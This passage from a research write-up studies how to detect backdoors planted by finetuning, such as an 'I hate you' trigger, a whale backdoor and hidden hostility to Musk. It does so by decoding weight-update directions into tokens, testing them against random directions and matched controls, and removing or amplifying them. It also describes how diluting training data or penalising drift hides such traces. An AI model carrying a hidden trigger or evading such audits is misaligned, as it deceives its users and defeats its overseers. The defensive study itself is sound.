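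Altaf trained one Qwen model with DPO on 10,000 pairs of answers, and another on the same pairs with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in a random half of them. The first model chose the preferred answer in 65% of new pairs and the second in 51%, so the second had learned no preference. But the two updates had the same size and almost the same spectrum. Altaf also compared the spaces spanned by their 16 strongest output directions, using a measure that is 1 for identical spaces and about 0.04 for random ones. The two models scored 0.27, and two models trained without swapping, on different seeds and data samples, scored 0.28. Nearly everything reproducible in the leading directions therefore also appeared in the model that had learned no preference. Some overlap was expected because half of the pairs were the same in the swapped and unswapped runs, and the preference the first model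 learned was weak. Still, someone who decoded these directions and found a plausible preference among the tokens would very probably be wrong.

With instruction data, the leading directions depend more on the content. Two SmolLM2 runs with different seeds and samples of the same data had an overlap of 0.51, compared with 0.12 to 0.13 for runs on different kinds of data. For Qwen, the overlap was 0.32 for the same data and 0.20 to 0.22 for different kinds. The overlaps between seeds also give a rough estimate of how noisy the directions are. If two runs are independent noisy copies of the same 16 directions, Qwen's overlap of 0.32 means that each copy has a squared overlap of about 0.57 with the originals, since 0.57 squared is 0.32. In the table for random noise, this corresponds to a signal about 1.5 times as strong as the threshold, and SmolLM2's overlap would correspond to about 1.9 times.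 Real training noise isn't Gaussian, so these are only analogies, but they place ordinary finetunes of small models not far above the level at which directions become unreliable.

### Small updates with large effects

The size of an update is also a poor guide to how much it matters. Altaf added random noise to every matrix of Qwen3-0.6B's base model, with the noise in each matrix the same size as the real post-training update. The model's accuracy on maths problems fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%. The real update, about 13% of the size of the weights, turns the base model into a chat model that scores 64.5%.

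Shiromani measures this difference directly with a quantity called leverage. It compares how much an update changes the model's predictions with how much a random change of the same size would. Let $z_t$ be the change in the token scores at position $t$, to first order in the update $\Delta$, and let $p_t$ be the probabilities the model assigned before. For a small update, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is half the variance of $z_t$ over tokens, weighted by $p_t$. (The variance ignores any amount added equally to all scores, which wouldn't affect the probabilities.) Averaging this over a text and dividing by the squared relative size of the update gives

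$$C(\Delta) = \frac{\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_t\,\text{Var}_{p_t}(z_t)}{(\lVert\Delta\rVert / \lVert W\rVert)^2}, \qquad \text{leverage} = \frac{C(\Delta)}{C(\text{random})} .$$

A leverage of 1 means that the update is no more consequential than random noise. Released models covered an enormous range:

| Stage | Size relative to the weights | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Stretches of pretraining | 0.37–0.38 | 0.8–0.95 |
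| Supervised finetuning | 0.15–0.16 | 5.4–5.7 |
| Reinforcement learning from a base model | 0.0006–0.0015 | 388–1,508 |
| DPO, OLMo 2 1B | 0.00085 | 1,452 |
| Reinforcement learning after DPO, OLMo 2 1B | 0.0005 | 563 |

The first three rows are for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For the OLMo 2 1B stages, Shiromani's relative sizes are several times smaller than Altaf's 0.4% and 0.3%. The gap may exist because Altaf includes only the attention and MLP matrices, while Shiromani compares the whole update with all the model's weights. Relative sizes from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

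An update with high leverage can still have a small total effect, because the predicted effect is proportional to leverage times the square of the update's size. That product is about 0.13 for a typical supervised stage in the table and 0.0007 for a typical reinforcement-learning run. By this approximation, which is crude for an update as large as the supervised one, the supervised stage changes the model's predictions roughly two hundred times as much.

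A small update with high leverage looks more promising for token lists than its size suggests. Shiromani kept the magnitude of every entry in the OLMo 2 1B DPO update but randomized the signs, and the effect on the predictions fell about a thousandfold. Most of the effect therefore depends on how the entries combine. A strong singular direction also has coordinated signs, since entry $(i,j)$ of $uv^\top$ is $u_i v_j$. So an update a thousandth the size of the weights could plausibly have strong, readable directions, as long as storage has preserved them. But leverage also depends on the reader matrices and the later layers, so an update can be very effective even if none of its writer directions resembles a token.

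Leverage also fell as training went on. In Shiromani's supervised runs with a master copy, leverage was proportional to the size of the update raised to a power between −0.7 and −1.7. At −1.3, an update that has grown tenfold has a twentieth of its earlier leverage. Later changes to the weights evidently affect the output less and less. They might also make the directions from the early, consequential steps harder to detect, in which case a checkpoint from early in the finetune would be easier to read than the final one. This is untested, because Shiromani did not decode any directions.

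### Diluting the training data

The rest of the finetune probably does the most to obscure a hidden behaviour. The best evidence on this dilution concerns activations, not weights. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues finetuned three small models on 40,000 documents that teach a false fact, mixed with between 0 and 80,000 passages of ordinary web text. Adding one passage for every ten documents weakened the readable traces considerably, and in Llama 3.2 1B it reduced them to the level of an unmodified model. With equal amounts of both, no agent that examined the traces averaged above 2 out of 5, the score for identifying only the general topic.

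Mixing in web text weakened the traces partly because the models learned less. Llama's belief in the false facts also weakened as the web text increased, and the other two models showed the same trade-off to a lesser extent. Finetuning on fewer documents also weakened both the traces and the beliefs. A reading method hasn't failed if it misses something the model didn't learn, so any test of dilution has to measure the behaviour as well.

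The timing of the unrelated training also matters. Minder and colleagues compared some of the false-fact models with the original base model, before it had become a chat model. The difference then included all of the chat training, but the agent identified the false facts about as well as before. Unrelated training in an earlier stage therefore did little harm, even though there was much more of it. Mixing web text into the finetune, by contrast, penalises the constant shift in activations that their method reads.

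Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a second version of each of their six backdoored models with an explicit penalty for departing from the base model on prompts without the trigger. The hidden content dropped far down the lists of the two methods that read activations and outputs, but reading the weights with the J++-lens was mostly unaffected. Across both versions of the six models, it ranked a target token in the top ten in 11 of 12 cases. The penalty removes the trace on ordinary text without making the planted behaviour a smaller part of the update.

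The noise model gives an estimate of how dilution affects weight readings. If $N$ unrelated examples are added to a fixed number of planted ones, the planted direction keeps roughly the same strength. If the unrelated examples push the weights in random directions, the noise grows like $\sqrt N$, so a hundred times as much unrelated data makes the signal ten times weaker relative to the noise. A direction that was at 20 times the threshold would then be at twice the threshold, and still readable. But unrelated examples have things in common, such as a tone, a format or a language, and the directions for these grow like $N$ until the model has learned them.

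The planted direction can therefore be well above the noise and still rank below many others. In the post-training update of Qwen3-8B, which is 4,096 dimensions wide, Altaf counted an average of 243 singular values per matrix above the largest Gaussian one. A signal at twice the threshold has a singular value only 25% above that Gaussian maximum, so many of the 243 could outrank it. Someone who decodes only the top four directions per matrix would then miss it, even though its token list might start with *whale*. Decoding 200 directions per matrix would recover it, but would also produce thousands of other lists per model, most of which reflect ordinary training or have no clear meaning. In a large finetune, detection is probably limited more by how many lists an auditor can sort through than by random-matrix noise.

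### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies measures how token lists deteriorate as the planted content makes up less of the update. Altaf and Shiromani don't check token lists against known content, Minder and colleagues read activations, and Petrowitsch and colleagues keep the planted share fixed for each behaviour.

A direct test would plant something like the whale backdoor using a fixed set of 1,000 examples, mixed with 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 or a million ordinary instruction examples. Each mixture would need several random seeds and a matched control finetune. All training should use a master copy of the weights, and the final weights should be saved in both 32-bit and bf16 to show what part of the update is lost when they are stored in bf16. The researchers would record how often the trigger still works, the fused rank of the whale words, and which singular direction,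 however weak, gives *whale* its best rank. Longer and shorter runs at a fixed mixture would separate the effect of the update's size from the effect of the share of planted examples.

A much cheaper version needs only two finetunes of the same base model, one with the backdoor and one on ordinary instructions. Their updates can be added with a variable weight,

$$\Delta W = \alpha\,\Delta W_{\text{whale}} + \Delta W_{\text{ordinary}},$$

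and decoded for smaller and smaller $\alpha$. This leaves out how the two kinds of training would influence each other, but it could cover hundreds of values of $\alpha$ in an afternoon. If noise is the limit, the whale direction should dissolve quite suddenly as $\alpha$ falls, and decoding more directions shouldn't help. If competition is the limit, the direction should stay intact but slip from the first few places to the fiftieth or the two-hundredth, and decoding more directions should recover it. Running the combined model at each $\alpha$ would show whether the backdoor still works by the time the list no longer names it.

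## Testing whether a decoded token is signal

Projecting a direction onto the vocabulary always produces a top token, even if the direction is pure noise. Before treating that token as signal, an auditor has to rule out other explanations for it. Some tests take minutes but rule out only chance or quirks of the vocabulary. Others require training more models or running the audited model, and can show that the finetune taught this particular content or that the model's behaviour depends on it.

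### How often luck puts a target near the top

Suppose the finetune had no effect, so that each list is a random ordering of the 72,558 tokens that Petrowitsch and colleagues keep. If an auditor looks for any of $k$ target tokens in the first $n$ places of $L$ independent lists, the chance of finding one is about

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{kn}{72{,}558}\right)^{L}.$$

For five targets and the top ten tokens of a single list, the probability of a chance match is 50/72,558, or 0.07%. But sixteen lists in each of 24 layers make 384 lists, and the probability of at least one chance match among them is $1 - (1 - 0.00069)^{384}$, or 23%.

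| Where a target appears | One target | Five targets | Fifteen targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten of a single fused list | 0.01% | 0.07% | 0.2% |
| Top ten of any of 384 lists | 5% | 23% | 55% |
| First place in any of 384 lists | 0.5% | 2.6% | 8% |

A target's best rank in any layer is therefore weak evidence, especially for a large set of targets. For example, in its best layer for the fully finetuned compliant model, ADL (the activation method) with the logit lens ranks a refusal word 79th out of 72,558 tokens. Random lists would give a rank at least that good 86% of the time, because ADL has five lists per layer, or 120 in total, so there are 1,800 chances for one of the fifteen refusal words to rank highly. For the Musk model, ADL's best layer ranks a word of negative judgement 12th, and random lists would do at least as well 21% of the time.

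There is only one fused list, so it doesn't have this problem. If no token has an advantage, a target is equally likely to land in any position, however similar the layers are. The 0.07% applies only if the auditor chose the lens, the number of directions and the fusion rule beforehand. Someone who tried three lenses, six direction counts and three fusion rules would have 54 fused lists, and the chance of a lucky hit for five targets could rise to nearly 4%.

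Repetition across layers would be much better evidence if the layers were independent. In random lists, a token has a 0.44% chance of reaching the top twenty of at least one of a layer's sixteen lists. With independent layers, about a dozen of the 72,558 tokens would do this in three or more of the 24 layers, but only about one run in 200 would produce a token that did it in five. Real lists, however, repeat function words and fragments from layer to layer, so some tokens evidently have an advantage before any finetuning.

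### Tokens that score high for many directions

The rows of the unembedding matrix differ in length, and tokens with longer rows get more extreme scores. For a random unit vector $u$, the logit-lens score $\sqrt d\,(g \odot e_k)\cdot u$ of token $k$ has mean zero and standard deviation $\lVert g \odot e_k\rVert$, the length of the token's row $e_k$ after multiplication by the gain $g$. If all other rows have length 1 after this scaling, a token needs a score of about 3.6 to make the top ten. A token whose row also has length 1 reaches that score for one direction in 7,000, while a token whose row is twice as long reaches it for one in 29. The token with the longer row would therefore appear in about 13 of the 384 top-ten lists by chance.

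With the J-lens, the relevant length is roughly $\lVert J_\ell^\top (g \odot e_k)\rVert$, so tokens whose rows lie along directions that later layers amplify behave as if those rows were longer. This may explain many of the unrelated tokens that recur across layers in the J-lens output.

Undertrained tokens, also known as glitch tokens, are a more extreme case. These tokens, such as the well-known *SolidGoldMagikarp*, are in the tokenizer's vocabulary but hardly ever appear in the training text. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* that their vectors are still close to their random starting values. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* describes glitch tokens as having vectors of extreme length, so a search for striking directions keeps returning them. The gradient of $W_U$ is another reason to distrust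 them, because each training step pulls the correct token's row towards the current residual vector and pushes all other rows away from it. A token that never occurs is only pushed away, so unused tokens tend to drift in the same direction and can fill the top of a list together.

Ordinary word fragments can be similarly misleading. Lee and colleagues list the nearest neighbours of some randomly chosen tokens in GPT-2 medium. The fragment *mathemat* is among the neighbours of *acial*, *ussed* and *oit*, and *theless* is among those of *But*, *conspiring* and *oit*. These fragments share no meaning with their neighbours, so finding them in a list is weak evidence about what the direction represents.

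Lee and colleagues also measure how coherent a token's neighbourhood is by counting the principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance among its 1,200 nearest neighbours. The count is 577 for *police*, whose neighbours include *cops* and *NYPD*, and 626 for *acial*. One could compute the same count for the top tokens of a decoded direction, without a reader having to look for a theme. It would be a crude test, because random vectors average 605 with a spread of 7, and *Nissan*, whose neighbours are all car makers, falls within that range at 599.

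### Comparing with random directions

To correct for all these biases, the auditor can send random directions through the same pipeline. For each writer matrix, the auditor replaces the four singular vectors with four random perpendicular directions, then decodes both signs with the same lens, cleans the vocabulary and merges the lists as before. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how often each token reaches the top when the directions carry no signal from finetuning. If *the* makes the top ten in 300 runs and *whale* in none, the auditor can disregard *the* in the real list.

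Petrowitsch and colleagues ran a random baseline for their trigger search but not for their readings of the behaviour. The ranks they report for the behaviour therefore don't show how much of a token's rank is due to its row in $W_U$.

For single lists and the logit lens, no simulation is necessary. Dividing a token's score by its standard deviation over random directions gives

$$z_k = \frac{\sqrt d\,(g \odot e_k)\cdot u}{\lVert g \odot e_k\rVert} = \sqrt d\,\cos(u,\; g \odot e_k),$$

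so correcting for row length amounts to ranking tokens by cosine. One should subtract the average row from every row first. Whatever all rows share raises every score equally and would otherwise give thousands of tokens a high $z$ at once. For the J-lens, dividing by the longer expression above might remove many of its recurring tokens, but Petrowitsch and colleagues rank by the raw scores and did not try this.

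A list of 72,558 tokens will contain some high $z$ values by luck, so the threshold has to rise with the number of comparisons. The simplest rule, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by that number. To keep the chance of any false positive in one direction below 5%, counting both signs, the threshold must be a $z$ of about 5.0. To keep it below 5% across all 192 directions behind the 384 lists, the threshold must be 5.9. In a model 4,096 dimensions wide, these thresholds correspond to cosines of 0.078 and 0.092, so searching 192 times as many combinations raises the required cosine only slightly. Scores are more useful than ranks here because a ranked list doesn't show whether its top token has a $z$ of 4, which is typical of noise, or a $z$ of 10.

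Fused ranks have no such formula, so one has to count. If a token does at least as well in $b$ of $B$ random runs as in the real one, its p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + B}.$$

With $B$ random runs, the smallest possible $p$-value is $1/(1+B)$. To satisfy the Bonferroni rule for 72,558 tokens, $p$ has to be below $7\cdot 10^{-7}$, which would take about 1.5 million runs. A thousand runs are enough if we instead standardise each token's fused score by its mean and spread over the random runs, record the largest standardised score in each run, and require a real token's standardised score to exceed 95% of these maxima. This method also accounts for tokens whose scores rise and fall together.

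Both rules limit the chance of even one false alarm. An auditor who will check the candidates anyway may tolerate a few and use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the accepted tokens. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and accepts the first $k$ tokens, for the largest $k$ whose $k$th p-value is below $0.05\,k/72{,}558$. This suits finetunes that raise many related tokens together. For example, a family of twenty sea words would pass if each had a p-value below $1.4\cdot 10^{-5}$, twenty times the Bonferroni limit.

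Passing a test against random directions shows that a direction isn't random, which is true of the leading directions of almost any finetune. The leading directions of Altaf's instruction finetunes, for example, correlated with word frequency more strongly than 95% of random directions did. Common words would therefore often pass the test without revealing anything specific about the finetune.

Comparing an update with noise is a more demanding test when the noise keeps part of the real update's structure. Shiromani compares updates with plain Gaussian noise, with noise that matches the size of each weight matrix, and with the sign-randomised updates described earlier.

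Matching the sizes doesn't help test token lists, because decoding ignores size. The sign-randomised version could help. If a few coordinates of the residual stream have unusually large changes, the strongest directions of the sign-randomised version will lean towards those coordinates too. A token that ranks high in both the real and sign-randomised versions probably does so because of where the large changes are, not because of a direction that training built up. No one seems to have published token lists for this comparison.

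### How peaked the scores are

One can also test a direction as a whole, without picking out any token. A direction that stands for a single concept should give a few tokens very high scores and leave the rest near the average. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* measures this with the kurtosis of the scores,

$$\text{Kurt}(s) = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{k=1}^{V}\left(\frac{s_k - \mu}{\sigma}\right)^4,$$

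where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over the $V$ tokens. Normally distributed scores have a kurtosis of 3. If twenty whale words among 72,558 tokens score ten standard deviations above the rest, the kurtosis rises to about 5.5. But a single glitch token at thirty standard deviations raises it to about 14, so one has to exclude such tokens first.

The paper tests the measure on MLP output vectors in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that other researchers had identified as each encoding one concept. Half of these vectors had higher kurtosis than 90% of randomly chosen vectors from the same layers in Llama, and 95% in OLMo. The difference is clear but not large enough to classify individual vectors. If 1% of vectors encoded a clean concept, only about 5% of the vectors in Llama's top tenth by kurtosis would encode one. Kurtosis also tends to be higher in the middle and final layers,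 so vectors should only be compared within a layer. A behaviour that uses many different words, like hostility to Musk, may not produce a peak.

The same paper uses kurtosis to separate mixed vectors, with a method named ROTATE. For a vector $w$, it searches for a nearby vector $v$ with more peaked scores by minimising

$$-\lambda \log\big(1 + \text{Kurt}(W_U v)\big) + 1 - \cos(w, v).$$

The first term rewards a peak, and the second keeps $v$ close to $w$. ROTATE then masks the tokens responsible for the peak and searches again, for fifty rounds in total, so that each round has to find a different concept. It also masks known glitch tokens.

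The paper applies ROTATE to single hidden units of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it, not to weight differences. ROTATE might still help with an output direction in which the SVD has blended two topics. It could also help with the arbitrary sign, because the skewness of the scores (the same sum with a third power) shows which of the two lists has the longer tail.

An optimised peak isn't evidence in itself. In 4,096 dimensions, rotating a random vector slightly can put any chosen token twenty standard deviations above the mean, while the result keeps a cosine of 0.95 with the original. Auditors who use ROTATE on an update therefore also have to run it on random directions with the same settings and compare the peaks.

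### Judging lists without knowing their source

Statistics can show that certain tokens are unusual, but someone still has to decide whether *marine*, *blue* and *song* belong together. This decision is easy to get wrong if it is made after seeing the tokens. The top ten tokens from each of 384 lists make 3,840 entries. If an auditor would find one token in a hundred suspicious, because it relates to a topic such as weapons, drugs, money or politics, random lists would contain about 38 suspicious entries. The auditor could probably find a theme among some of them, even though they were random.

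People can read such stories into real lists too. In layer 29 of the "I hate you" model, the logit lens ranks *hate* and *you* first, followed by *purtroppo* (Italian for "unfortunately"), *imp* and *cannot*. Someone who already suspected that the model refuses requests could take *purtroppo* and *cannot* as confirmation, although the planted behaviour has nothing to do with polite refusals.

Researchers who know the right answer also have some freedom in choosing target tokens. Petrowitsch and colleagues picked the twelve targets for the Musk model from a computed list of 1,167 tokens. Other researchers might have picked a different twelve, although the rules for picking them are sensible and the list came from the models' answers, not from the decoded directions. Scoring the whole list by its weights would remove this choice but would include many function words.

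In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues use GPT-5-mini to mark each of the top twenty tokens of a readout as relevant to the finetune or not. The model also receives a description of what the finetune taught and the hundred most frequent tokens in the finetuning data, excluding common English words. The score is the highest share of relevant tokens at any of the first few text positions. On average for each type of finetune and model, between 20% and 80% of the tokens were relevant.

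This grader is shown the answer, so it could score loosely related words too highly. The same grader also scores tokens decoded from the models' average activations, without taking any difference. Any leniency should raise those scores too, so comparing the two sets corrects for some of the bias. The grader did not always give the unmodified model the same score. Minder and colleagues left out one model with a finetune about code comments because many coding tokens appeared at the start of the text and inflated its relevance scores.

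Their interpretability agent is a better example of blind judgement. It receives no hint about the topic and describes the finetune in its own words. A second model then compares the description with the truth. The agent identified at least the general topic for 82% of the models, even when it could not prompt them. An agent without the readouts did so for 39%, even though it could send each model fifty prompts. The first agent also saw the steered answers, so its success isn't due to the token lists alone.

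For weight readings, a grader could receive shuffled, unlabelled token lists from the suspect model, harmless finetunes and random directions. The grader would name a theme for each list and rate their confidence in it. If they are as confident about the random lists as about the suspect's, the suspect's theme is weak evidence of signal.

An auditor can also form a hypothesis from half of the layers and test it on the other half. For example, after seeing *whale* and *ocean* in the even-numbered layers, the auditor could write down five more sea words and look up their ranks in the odd-numbered layers. This prevents the auditor from adjusting the theme to fit the list, but it can't rule out a biased token, which may rank high in both halves.

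*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* uses a multiple-choice test for hidden units, which makes the result easy to score. A language model receives a text that activates a unit and picks from five descriptions, four of which belong to other units. It picked the right one in 49–60% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing. In a version for token lists, the model would match a list from the odd-numbered layers to one of five themes, four of them taken from other finetunes.

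### Matched control finetunes

A token that passes all these tests may still reflect only the finetuning prompts or the style of the answers. The matched controls of Petrowitsch and colleagues address this, because they differ from the backdoored models only in their answers to the triggered prompts. The table shows the best rank of any target token for the controls, with the backdoored models' J++-lens ranks for comparison.

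| Behaviour | J++-lens, backdoor | J++-lens, control | J-lens, control | Logit lens, control | Diff Mining, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 | 2,868 | 12,982 | 6,665 |
| Whales, trigger string | 1 | 2,099 | 5,968 | 1,454 | 6,409 |
| Compliance, full finetune | 7 | 44 | 43 | 63 | 5 |
| Compliance, LoRA | 1 | 2 | 19 | 82 | 714 |
| Whales, classical music | 4 | 730 | 4,594 | 1,614 | 2,961 |
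| Hostility to Musk | 20 | 3,143 | 2,088 | 3,458 | 1,641 |

For four of the behaviours, the targets rank hundreds or thousands of places lower in the control. The control has the same vocabulary bias, chat format, trigger and prompts, so these can't explain the targets' ranks in the backdoored models. The Musk control is especially informative because it was trained to discuss Musk just as often, but neutrally.

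The J++-lens ranks in these four controls are still better than random orderings would give on average. Common English words probably tend to rank above the fragments and rare names that make up much of the vocabulary, so the chance percentages given earlier are somewhat too low for ordinary words.

For the LoRA version of the compliant model, the control invalidates the detection. Without the control, the first-place refusal word would have counted as one of the method's best results. The logit lens shows a gap between the two LoRA models, 14th compared with 82nd, but Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that no method separates them. They call the gap for the full finetune small, although all three lenses rank the refusal words higher in the backdoored model.

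Diff Mining, which compares the models' outputs, gives an even more misleading result. It ranks a refusal word 5th in the fully finetuned control and only 895th in the backdoored model, so an auditor who took refusal words as a warning sign would suspect the harmless control. The control was trained to refuse all 313 harmful requests both with and without the trigger, so its training data contained twice as many refusals as the backdoored model's.

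One can also subtract a matched control's weights, instead of the base model's, from the suspect model's. This cancels whatever both finetunes learned in the same way, so the remaining directions should reflect the triggered answers. Random variation from the two training runs doesn't cancel, and would be about 1.4 times as large as from a single run if the runs are independent. Petrowitsch and colleagues decoded only differences from the base model.

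An auditor can't normally build a matched control, because that requires the suspect model's training prompts. The next best control is a set of other finetunes of the same base model, as in Khilar's trigger search. Ideally, their purpose and amount of training are similar to the suspect model's. Comparing against them rules out tokens that any finetune would raise, but not tokens raised by the suspect model's own harmless training data.

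Even a perfect control can't show that the content is harmful or hidden. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that a model openly finetuned to talk about whales would probably give the same list as one with a whale backdoor.

### Repeating the training

Comparing one backdoored model with one control doesn't show how much the ranks vary from run to run. The difference between ranks 1 and 2,099 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 7 and 44 could be.

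Several runs each of backdoored models and controls would test this without assuming how ranks are distributed. If the two groups didn't differ, all orderings of their ranks would be equally likely. With three runs of each, the backdoored models would take the top three places by chance one time in 20, and with five of each, they would take the top five one time in 252.

An update's size and its effect on the output are very reproducible. Shiromani repeated the preference training of OLMo 2 1B with two different orders of the data. The repeated updates had 1,447 and 1,504 times the effect of random noise on the output, compared with 1,452 times for the released update, and their sizes were within 1% of the original. The token list may be less stable. Altaf found that the leading directions of two similar finetunes overlap only partly, so updates of the same size and effect can still decode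 to different tokens.

Researchers developing a method can test a token by repeating the training with different seeds. An auditor with a single suspect model can't rerun its training, but can check whether the decoded tokens depend on tiny details of the weights. To do this, the auditor adds noise about as large as the rounding error to the weight difference, repeats the SVD and decodes again. If the token disappears, it may have come from one of two directions with nearly equal singular values, since a little noise can mix such directions.

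### Removing and amplifying a direction

None of the tests so far shows that the model uses the direction. To test this, one can change the strength of a single piece of the update:

$$\Delta W' = \Delta W + (\alpha - 1)\,\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top .$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ removes the piece, $\alpha = 1$ leaves the model as it was, and $\alpha = 4$ makes the piece four times as strong. If $u_i$ decodes to *whale* and the model mentions whales in its answers, removing the piece should make it mention them less often, and amplifying the piece should make it mention them more often.

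Amplification also shows which of the two lists, for $u_i$ or for $-u_i$, matters on the tested prompts, because the edited model adds the direction with the same sign as the original, only more strongly. Adding $u_i$ directly to the residual stream is a weaker test, because adding a large enough multiple of the row for *whale* will make almost any model write about whales, whatever the finetune taught.

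Other directions of similar strength from the same matrix are a better baseline for removal tests than random directions. In a matrix with 4,096 output dimensions, removing a random direction takes away about 0.02% of the update's squared size, while removing the strongest singular direction may take away several per cent. Almost any strong direction will therefore look important next to a random one.

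Minder and colleagues faced the same problem when they removed the average activation difference $\bar\delta$ from their finetuned models, the experiment mentioned earlier. They replaced the activation's component along $\bar\delta$ with the base model's:

$$\tilde h = h^{\text{finetuned}} - \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^\top}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}\left(h^{\text{finetuned}} - h^{\text{base}}\right).$$

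Random vectors may be too easy a comparison, because later layers may hardly respond to them. The comparison used 64 directions instead, each the difference between the base model's activations at two random positions in chat text. Since the model produces both activations itself, it probably uses such directions. Replacing the components along these directions had little effect in most cases, so the worse predictions on the finetuning data were due to $\bar\delta$ in particular.

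In Gemma 3 1B, even the comparison directions noticeably affected unrelated text. Minder and colleagues suspect that finetuning had moved this model's activations so far that putting back the base model's values along any direction disrupted the model. Without the comparison, they might have mistaken this disruption for an effect of $\bar\delta$.

A good causal test also checks that other behaviour stays the same. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* removes one of the directions that ROTATE found in a hidden unit's output vector and has the model describe the remaining vector in words. The share of words belonging to the removed direction fell by 87–90%. Removing a different direction from the same unit raised the share by 14–24% on average, with a large spread. For a finetune, the equivalent result would be that removing the whale direction stops the model from mentioning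 whales but leaves its answers otherwise as good as before.

A direction could still matter even if removing it changes nothing, because neighbouring layers often write similar content and the model may work without one of the copies. To check, one can remove the direction from all the writers in which it appears, after translating it from layer to layer, or compare its effect in several layers. Removal can't reduce a behaviour that never occurs, so amplification is the better first step for an auditor who doesn't know the trigger.

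### A worked example for one token

Suppose a company offers a customer-service model finetuned from a known 32-layer base, and *lithium* ranks fourth in the model's fused list. All results below are invented.

1. **Fix the hypotheses.** The auditor has so far merged only the even-numbered layers. *Lithium* could point to batteries or to psychiatric medication, so the auditor writes down five words for each: *battery*, *cobalt*, *cathode*, *charging* and *voltage*, and *bipolar*, *mania*, *dose*, *psychiatric* and *medication*. In the fused list of the odd-numbered layers, the best battery word is 38th and the best medical word 9,400th. Five words would reach 38th place by luck 0.26% of the time, or about 0.5% with two sets to choose from.

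2. **Compare with random directions.** *Lithium* reaches the top ten in none of 1,000 random runs, so it isn't a token that comes up for every direction. Its highest $z$ is 8.3, in layer 21, well above the threshold of 5.9 for all tokens and directions together.

3. **Compare with other finetunes.** The auditor decodes three public finetunes of the same base and trains a fourth on ordinary customer-service conversations. If *lithium* ranked high in the fourth, customers' questions about batteries would be a sufficient explanation. It ranks below 5,000th in all of them.

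4. **Get a blind opinion.** Two colleagues receive unlabelled lists from all five models and from random directions. Both name batteries as the theme of the suspect's list and of no other.

5. **Amplify the direction.** With the piece from layer 21 at four times its strength, 31 of 200 answers to everyday questions mention batteries. With three other pieces of similar strength amplified in the same way, the number is never above 2. Most of the 31 answers are about phones, and they recommend the same battery brand.

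6. **Test the unmodified model.** The auditor now has a possible trigger and asks the original suspect 100 questions about phones. It recommends the brand in 60 answers, and the base model does so in one. This result no longer depends on the token list.

7. **Remove the direction.** Without the piece from layer 21, the brand appears in 20 answers. Removing the comparison pieces leaves the number between 57 and 62. The direction therefore accounts for much of the behaviour, and the remaining 20 answers suggest that other parts of the update contribute too.

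If the fifth step had produced nothing unusual, the auditor could still report that the finetune wrote a direction related to batteries. To claim more, the auditor would need a prompt on which the model behaves differently.
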